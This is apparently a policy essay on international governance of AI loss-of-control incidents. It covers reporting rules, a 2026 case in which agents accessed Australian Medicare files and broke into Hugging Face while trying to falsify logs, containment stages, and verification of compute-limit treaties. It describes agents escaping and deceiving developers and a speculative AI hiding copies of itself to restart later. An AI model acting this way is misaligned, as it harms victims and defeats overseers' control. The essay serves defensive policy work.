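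These deadlines can make an international one ineffective. Suppose the United States promises to notify China within 24 hours of learning about an escaped agent. A Californian company discovers the escape on 1 March and reports it on 16 March, as the law allows. The report goes to a state emergency office, which may need another day or two to find the right person in Washington. The federal government then notifies Beijing within 24 hours, keeping its promise even though the agent has been loose for more than two weeks. An international agreement could prevent this delay by having each government require its developers to report any intrusion abroad within, say, 12 hours.

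The definitions leave out even more than the deadlines do. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Harm is "catastrophic" if a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The theft of a model, for example, doesn't count until somebody is hurt, and the developer may never learn that anyone was. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

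Near misses mostly go unreported too. California law doesn't require companies to report them, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. Under the European Code, a near miss can appear in a report about a serious incident, but only in updates every four weeks or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends. The Code has no channel for reporting a near miss that isn't connected to a serious incident.

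Companies also have little incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues note that the developer is usually best placed to see a hazard and has the least institutional reason to disclose it. Aviation keeps accident investigations separate from decisions about blame, which has encouraged airlines and crews to report their mistakes. A company whose agent copied hospital records still shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting promptly, so a government could agree only not to use the report itself as evidence against the company. Victims could still sue on other evidence, and the government could fine companies that report late.

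Countries that are affected by AI incidents but have no frontier developer also have gaps in their reporting rules. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding law. Incident reports usually went through channels that governments had built for other purposes. For example, a hospital might report an intrusion to a data protection office, where nobody would think to ask whether an AI agent was responsible. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Countries could start by adding a question about AI agents to their existing breach forms.

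### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks later. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report covers the July dates in this table.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent accesses the Medicare files | OpenAI had not told Australia |
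| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare files, 84 days after the access | OpenAI and the Australian government |
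| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses the access | The public |

#### Hugging Face

A reporting duty could not have made OpenAI give notice before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't know the agents were its own. Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack first. A quick way for it to ask every frontier developer whether the agents were theirs would probably have helped more than a stricter reporting deadline.

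If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the European Code's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July. California's loss-of-control clause requires death or injury, but its deception clause might have applied because the agents tried to falsify logs. The test wasn't designed to bring out deception, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI in particular and whether they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the clause applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. Schwab and colleagues record that OpenAI published an account in July, so the Californian deadline would have added little.

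Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, other governments should have heard about the break-in at once unless OpenAI could confirm on 20 July that it was able to stop all the agents. It is less clear whether a rule based on crossing a border would apply, because both companies are based in the United States. The illustrative draft threshold would have covered the break-in only if the agents had entered a system in the other country.

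Earlier notice could have limited what, if anything, the agents did after 13 July and given other companies a week's warning to check their own systems, though it could not have prevented the break-in.

#### The Medicare portal

The 84 days include any time before OpenAI noticed the access, so it may have known for less time than that before reporting it. If it noticed in June, a 15-day rule would have required a report by mid-July, but if it noticed on 9 September, it told Australia within a day. A rule whose deadline starts at discovery should therefore also require companies to look for incidents, such as by regularly searching their agents' logs for unauthorized access to outside systems.

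It is also doubtful that any of the four rules in the table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law requires a report only when an incident involves injury, catastrophic harm or deception. The European Code might cover the access as a serious breach, but the report would go to Brussels. Under these rules, the information a foreign victim needs goes to the developer's home authorities or to European ones, and somebody still has to pass it on to the victim.

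Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the response depends on when the incident is assessed. While the agent was still taking files, the incident would have called for escalation, because stopping the agent required action in another country. Once it had stopped, only Australia had suffered confirmed harm, so the incident would have led to an alert at most, and perhaps to nothing, unless the damage had consequences elsewhere. After an 84-day delay, an international incident may therefore no longer seem to need a notice. The nuclear rule avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the effects could cross a border. The illustrative draft also avoids it, and would have given the United States 24 hours to give notice once it had good reason to believe that the agent had entered the portal.

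With a notice in June, Australian officials could have examined fresh logs, checked similar portals and decided sooner whether to inform the public, though they could not have undone the access. Notice might also have affected the July incident. The break-in at Hugging Face began 23 days after the Medicare access, within the 30-day period for incidents with a common technical cause. If the two incidents had such a cause and OpenAI had found it in June, the company might have tightened its tests in time. This is speculative, but the possibility of such links is why Gomez and colleagues want officials to look for patterns.

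### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher divides the management of a loss-of-control incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the one in the American government's standard guide for computer security incidents. When an incident crosses a border, governments also have to notify each other and should review it together afterwards.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who acts | What can go wrong |
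|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices that an agent is out of bounds | The developer, or technicians at the victim | Each sees only part of the incident |
| Confirm | They establish whether an AI did it, whose it is, and whether it is still running | The developer's engineers and the victim, with help from an AI institute | Logs are missing or false |
| Notify | Affected states receive a warning | The government of the country where the agent was running | The company hasn't told that government |
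| Contain | The agent loses the ability to do more harm | The developer, cloud companies and network operators; governments if that isn't enough | Some of the machines are in a third country |
| Recover | Engineers remove remaining copies and restore services | The owners of the affected systems and emergency authorities | Someone reconnects too early |
| Review | Investigators find out which safeguard failed | Both governments, the developer and outside experts | Lawyers advise everyone to say nothing |

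Detection still depends heavily on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) warns that open-source models are especially hard to monitor because people can run and modify them with little oversight. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

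Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures by how much they disrupt everyone else. In Class 0, the response stays within a single data centre and the developer may be able to handle it alone. In Class 1, authorities restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud region or cutting network links. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure, including electrical power, on a large scale, accepting enormous harm to prevent something worse. The response to the July break-in was Class 0, as far as the public record shows.

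The right response also depends on the type of incident. If several AI systems have started to interact faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which disconnect systems automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI system is actively resisting control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, with higher authorities approving each one and no easing of the response until someone has verified that the danger is over. Governments could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, but they should tell neighbouring countries about them, because a country that suddenly loses a network link during a crisis may take it for a hostile act.

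Stopping an AI system doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts it once governments relax their restrictions. This is speculative, and no known incident has come close to it, but a simpler version is realistic. If copies of an agent are running in two countries, both may disconnect the affected servers, but one may finish its clean-up and reconnect while a copy survives in the other. That copy can then spread back. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the threat gone before anyone lifts the restrictions, and suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" first.

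### What states still have to work out

None of these frameworks specifies who decides that an emergency has begun. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies to escalating risks. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria but leave open which institutions would apply them. Two governments could reach opposite answers to the same eight questions if one has the developer's logs and the other can see only the damage. They could at least agree to talk whenever either of them concludes that there is an emergency.

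Speed also conflicts with certainty. Gruetzemacher says that the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and admits that this may be hard to get quickly. His framework leaves out verification and geopolitics, which another state would care about most. If the United States asked China to shut down a cloud region because a rogue agent was running there, China would want proof. It might also suspect that the request was meant to damage a Chinese company.

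A country that shuts down servers to stop an AI agent loses the services that run on them, while much of the benefit may go to others. It could reasonably ask who will compensate its hospitals and businesses. A country with neither the developer nor the victim has even less reason to cooperate, and a poor country may lack the engineers to carry out a request it agrees with. If the agent runs on an open-weight model that someone downloaded anonymously, there may be no company to notify and no operator to give orders to.

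Governments can start with small requests. One state could give another its evidence and ask it to have a company suspend a named account or server for 24 hours. The second state would have to answer within two hours, and could refuse if it gave a reason. If the evidence turned out to be poor, the company would have lost a day's use of the account or server. After a few such requests, each government would know how much evidence the other needs, and they will have to know this before either asks for a whole data centre to be suspended.

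## Moving from talks to limits that can be checked

An incident channel helps once an AI system has escaped. To make escapes less likely, governments would have to limit what their developers build, and check that other governments did the same.

### From a sentence to a treaty

Commitments range from a sentence in a declaration to a treaty with inspectors. The table gives one example text for each kind. The conditional slowdown comes from *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023. The treaty is a draft from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

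| Commitment | Text | What it forbids or requires | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statement | Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | AI must remain under human direction, insight and control | Nothing definite |
| Red line | Statement by scientists in Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system copies or improves itself without human approval | An agent copies itself to a server that nobody approved |
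| Shared safety requirement | Companies' commitments at Seoul, May 2024 | Each company sets a limit on risk and doesn't develop or deploy a model that exceeds it | A company releases a model above its own limit |
| Conditional slowdown | *Coordinated Pausing* | A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities stops and tells the others, who stop similar work | A developer carries on, or hides the result |
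| Treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Nobody trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computing | A training run above that amount, anywhere |

States give up more with each row, but the stronger commitments aren't always harder to check. An inspector can count chips and estimate how much computing they have done, but would find it much harder to establish whether a human really approved a change an AI system made to itself.

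*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the conditional slowdown gives companies a reason to test carelessly, because a company that tests its models thoroughly and reports a failure loses months of work. Governments could reduce this problem by having an AI institute choose the tests.

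### Red lines

At the UN in September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviours and uses that must never occur, and to enforce the agreement. They left the choice of red lines to governments, which probably made the call easier to sign. By early December 2026 there was no sign that governments would meet the deadline.

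Red lines are attractive because a government can accept one without slowing the rest of its AI industry, but they are hard to word precisely. For example, the Beijing scientists' line rules out AI that improves itself without human approval. It is unclear whether a company crosses that line if an AI system writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves each change after a quick look. This question will come up soon, because leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research.

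A red line can also forbid something that no government can promise to prevent. If a treaty had banned AI agents from breaking into outside computers, the United States would have breached it in July 2026, even though OpenAI hadn't intended the break-in at Hugging Face. Negotiators could instead write a duty that developers can fulfil. For example, each state could prohibit tests of autonomous agents unless someone can cut the agents' connections within five minutes, which an inspector could check by timing the disconnection.

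### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures at launch, from people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. The count rose to 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

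The signatories asked the US government to help build, through an international effort, the tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder notes that they disagree among themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow down.

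The letter contains no limit, trigger or date, so a government could satisfy it by paying for research. That would still be useful, since some of the tools will take years to develop.

In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter that the New York State Assembly published, they called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development themselves. But an agreement between companies to hold back products might break competition law, and it would not bind companies that stayed out, including Chinese ones.

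### The draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think it could take decades to learn how to build it safely, and their draft would stop anyone from building it before then. The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
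|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Exceptions are possible for safe uses such as medical technology. The upper limit is low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones like them.

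The draft would also control chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and new chips would be tracked from the factory.

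Research restrictions are the most controversial part. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and authorities could prohibit it outright. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into methods of training across many scattered sites. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because better methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

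Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An inspection can follow at 24 hours' notice, but only if every member of the Executive Council consents. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The proposal relies partly on the two countries' own intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

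Penalties start with closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another country's AI hardware, even if that country had never joined the agreement, and parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many lawyers would object that the Charter refers to an armed attack and that training a model isn't one.

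In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that governments did not want to adopt it. The plan is most useful to diplomats as a list of what a strict limit would involve.

### How governments could lose the option

A government that doesn't want to restrain AI today may want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett uses the draft treaty as his model of restraint, and works at the same institute as Scher.

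| Group | Examples | Hardest to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Untracked chips spread; factories multiply | Difficult |
| Computing limits stop working | Training needs less computing; developers train across scattered sites | Almost impossible |
| Someone creates a dangerous model | A developer trains it, or its weights get out | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI; companies lobby; states refuse inspectors | Difficult |

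None of the five political obstacles is in the "almost impossible" category. A government can change its mind about inspectors, but it can't undo the discovery of an efficient training method. This is the best argument for taking cheap technical steps while the politics are still unfavourable. Barnett wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor them, require developers to report new capabilities, and exchange information with rivals about the locations of large data centres. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

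One of his recommendations could undermine the others. He wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. China, which already resents such controls, may be less willing to share the location of its data centres with the governments that impose them.

Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he favors acting early. That is reasonable for inexpensive measures like a chip register, but less persuasive for expensive ones, because someone could make the same argument for them at any date.

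### How one side would check on the other

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: checking that declared chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to declared chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power. Six methods could contribute to that search.

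**Declared data centres.** Each government lists its large data centres, what is in them and who runs them. The other side still needs its own way to detect undeclared sites, such as satellites, but if it finds a large data centre that isn't on the list, the government has to explain why. No two rival states exchange such lists today, but outsiders can already compile part of one. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it was looking only for large facilities.

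**Chip records** are promising because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Records show who bought a chip, but not necessarily where it is, and they miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The companies have sales records, but there is no international register.

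**On-site inspection.** Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include taking sample chips apart, aren't feasible yet. Where a government won't admit foreign inspectors, they could direct someone with a camera through the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers this less effective than a visit but somewhat less intrusive.

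**Monitoring built into chips.** Timing a signal could help to prove where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as highly effective but novel. It is harder to verify what a chip is doing. Connecting chips with slow cables is a simple aid, because training requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Built-in monitoring that can resist a hostile government doesn't exist yet, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected it to take two to five more years. Until then, inspectors may have to stay on site or make sure that the chips are switched off.

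**National intelligence.** Governments can already look for data centres using satellites, spies and studies of power grids. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that these methods would have difficulty detecting underwater data centres and training spread over many small sites. A government may also hesitate to accuse another publicly, because the evidence could expose a spy.

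**Whistleblowers.** Engineers, electricians and suppliers may notice things that satellite images don't show. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 50 people, it is about 40%. This assumes they decide independently, which is doubtful if they all fear the same police. Some countries protect whistleblowers by law, but no international scheme does. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum. An American engineer can speak to a journalist at much less risk than an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory, so the US would probably learn less from whistleblowers than China would.

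Checking compliance with a ban on research is harder still, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some for exposing covert projects and others for monitoring organisations that could easily return to forbidden work.

### Would anyone find a hidden training run?

Suppose a country signs the draft treaty, hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse, and trains a model up to the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and then beyond it.

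1. **Speed.** Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed, using numbers stored in a compact 8-bit format. That gives about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁷ for 1,000 chips.
2. **Time.** Dividing 10²⁴ by 9.89 × 10¹⁷ gives about 1.01 million seconds, or 11.7 days.
3. **Power.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 1,000 would use 1.3. That is about an eighth of what satellites can reliably detect.
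4. **Records.** Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million chips to a specific company. The hidden chips would amount to 0.02% of those.
5. **Cost.** At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which is little for a state.

Satellites would probably miss the warehouse, and the training would be over in less than two weeks. The best chance of discovery would be in the months before, while people were buying and installing the chips. Repeating the calculation for other sizes shows at what size detection becomes difficult.

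| H100s | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power in megawatts | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 130 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 13 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 1.3 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 | 0.13 | Starting to become quite difficult |
| 16 | 731 | 0.02 | Likely to be challenging |

A run that used 1,000 times as much computing would be harder to hide. It would take 32 years on 1,000 chips. On 100,000 chips it would take 117 days, but the site would use 130 megawatts. Verification therefore works much better against very large training runs than against runs near the draft's limit. Negotiators could choose a higher limit that is easier to check, but it would allow more capable models.

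Better training methods would gradually weaken either limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years it would be 1/27 of today's amount, so a group of 16 chips, small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring, could do in 27 days what now takes it two years. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of as much as 60 a year. At that rate, the same 16 chips would need 12 days after one year.

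### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of what an AI inspectorate would have to do. It keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects more than 700 declared facilities, and uses cameras, seals and satellite images. It also takes environmental samples, which can reveal nuclear work that a government hasn't declared, but a wiped chip may hold no comparable trace of its past use.

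AI models can also be copied, whereas a country that hands over eight kilograms of plutonium no longer has it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training creates many copies. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who arrive after training have far more places to search. This is why both he and Scher want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

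Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold, since the IAEA has for decades used eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its limits as training became more efficient. Under the draft treaty, the inspectorate's technical director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

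Nuclear safeguards haven't worked everywhere. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and tested one. The world has so far survived these failures. Scher and colleagues fear that it would not survive even one such failure with superintelligence, so they need a stricter system than the nuclear one, even though AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons.

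The more encouraging precedent is a political one, the limit on underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap these tests at 150 kilotons, but argued for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Barnett points out that the two rivals later accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. A joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre could serve the same purpose as the 1988 measurements.

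### The case against limits

#### The United States

The American government has rejected global governance of AI outright. Its best argument is that a strict treaty would bring definite losses in return for uncertain protection. The United States would give up its lead and let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, while China might still hide 1,000 chips in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would end the American lead and could leak sensitive information. Restrictions on research might also conflict with the American constitution's free-speech protections. The courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it.

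The argument is strong against the draft treaty but weaker against the tools for verifying compliance with one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that enforcing export controls could test verification methods for later agreements. The United States could develop these methods for its own purposes and decide afterwards whether to negotiate.

#### China

China has called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms but has not agreed to slow down. A freeze could keep it in second place permanently, and the draft's restrictions on chip research would take effect while China is still building its own chip industry. Chinese officials could see such limits as a new form of American export controls. They may also distrust American calls for pacing, since Amodei, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", has also warned against authoritarian governments building more powerful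 models than the United States, according to Willison.

In return, the draft offers China valuable legal access to the AI chips that Washington now denies it. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but the chips would have to be in monitored buildings, and chip-making equipment would still need approval from both powers. Beijing might accept this exchange if it worried enough about loss of control, but many American politicians would find it hard to accept.

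#### Those who fear concentrated power

The draft treaty is good evidence for critics such as LeCun, who object to centralised control of AI. Companies that trained a large model before the treaty could keep selling it, while newcomers could never train a competitor. The United States and China would decide what everyone else may train. A university in Brazil, for example, would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model.

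Supporters of open-weight models have a related concern, because a computing limit would restrict how far people can adapt these models, and a rule against releasing dangerous weights would restrict them more. An open letter from the same summer, which Willison describes, defended open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, though the company says it has never advocated a ban on such models.

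Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply works only if superintelligence is likely to be built and to obey its owners. Someone who doubts that will see only the new powers governments would gain. Negotiators could answer part of the objection by adding other countries to the council from the start and setting an expiry date for its powers.

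#### Those who want a halt

Some people think only a halt would be adequate. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues give the main argument for stopping early. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a limit that applies only after a model behaves dangerously may come too late. A short pause might also end before researchers had learned how to control such systems.

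If supporters of a halt are right about the danger, a mild agreement might make matters worse by leading the public to think governments have solved the problem. But no government with a leading AI industry is considering a halt, and a halt would also require steps such as counting chips. Scher and colleagues accept this and describe a path that starts with modest measures.

### Small steps under low trust

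Their path begins with a joint declaration, early research on verification and limited sharing of information about chips. In the second stage, the two powers tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only in the third stage, and the full treaty comes in the fourth.

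Under low trust, each step should be useful even if the next one never happens, and the other side should be able to check it with what it already has. An illustrative version might go like this:

1. Each side lists its data centres above 100 megawatts, and the other compares the list with its satellite images.
2. If the lists hold up for a year, each side gives a week's notice of any training run above an agreed size.
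3. Each side lets the other inspect one commercial data centre and try out its measuring equipment.
4. Both accept a limit on training for 12 months. It expires unless both renew it.

If one side breaks a promise, both go back one step instead of abandoning the whole arrangement. An expiry date makes the limit easier to accept, because neither government has to trust the other for long. Giving notice of a training run is also a smaller sacrifice for the leading country than stopping it.

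Limits could also take effect only after a particular event. For instance, if an AI agent escaped and its developer couldn't stop it within a day, both countries might suspend tests of that kind of agent until engineers from both sides had reviewed what happened. Neither country would have to suspend any tests before then. However, the rule would give companies another reason to hide an escape, and the two governments would have to agree that the event had occurred. Both sides could choose a small group of scientists in advance to decide this within a week.

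Staged commitments can fail in several ways. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a slow start gives cheaters time to hide chips. A government may stop at the easy steps and present them as a success while training methods improve. One side might find evidence of a possible violation that it can't share without exposing its source, and then have to either make a vague accusation or stay silent. A new president might also drop the arrangement, as happened with the Geneva talks.

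The greatest danger would come late, if a country with many chips decided to leave. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to give up its chips or disable them. Yet 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so a government that refused to hand over its chips could pass the limit before the others had agreed on a response. They would then have to choose between accepting this and using force. Scher and colleagues mention giving each power switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries. Either would require more trust than the United States and China have now, so the two governments would be wise to settle how a party can leave before they agree on any limit that would be dangerous to abandon.
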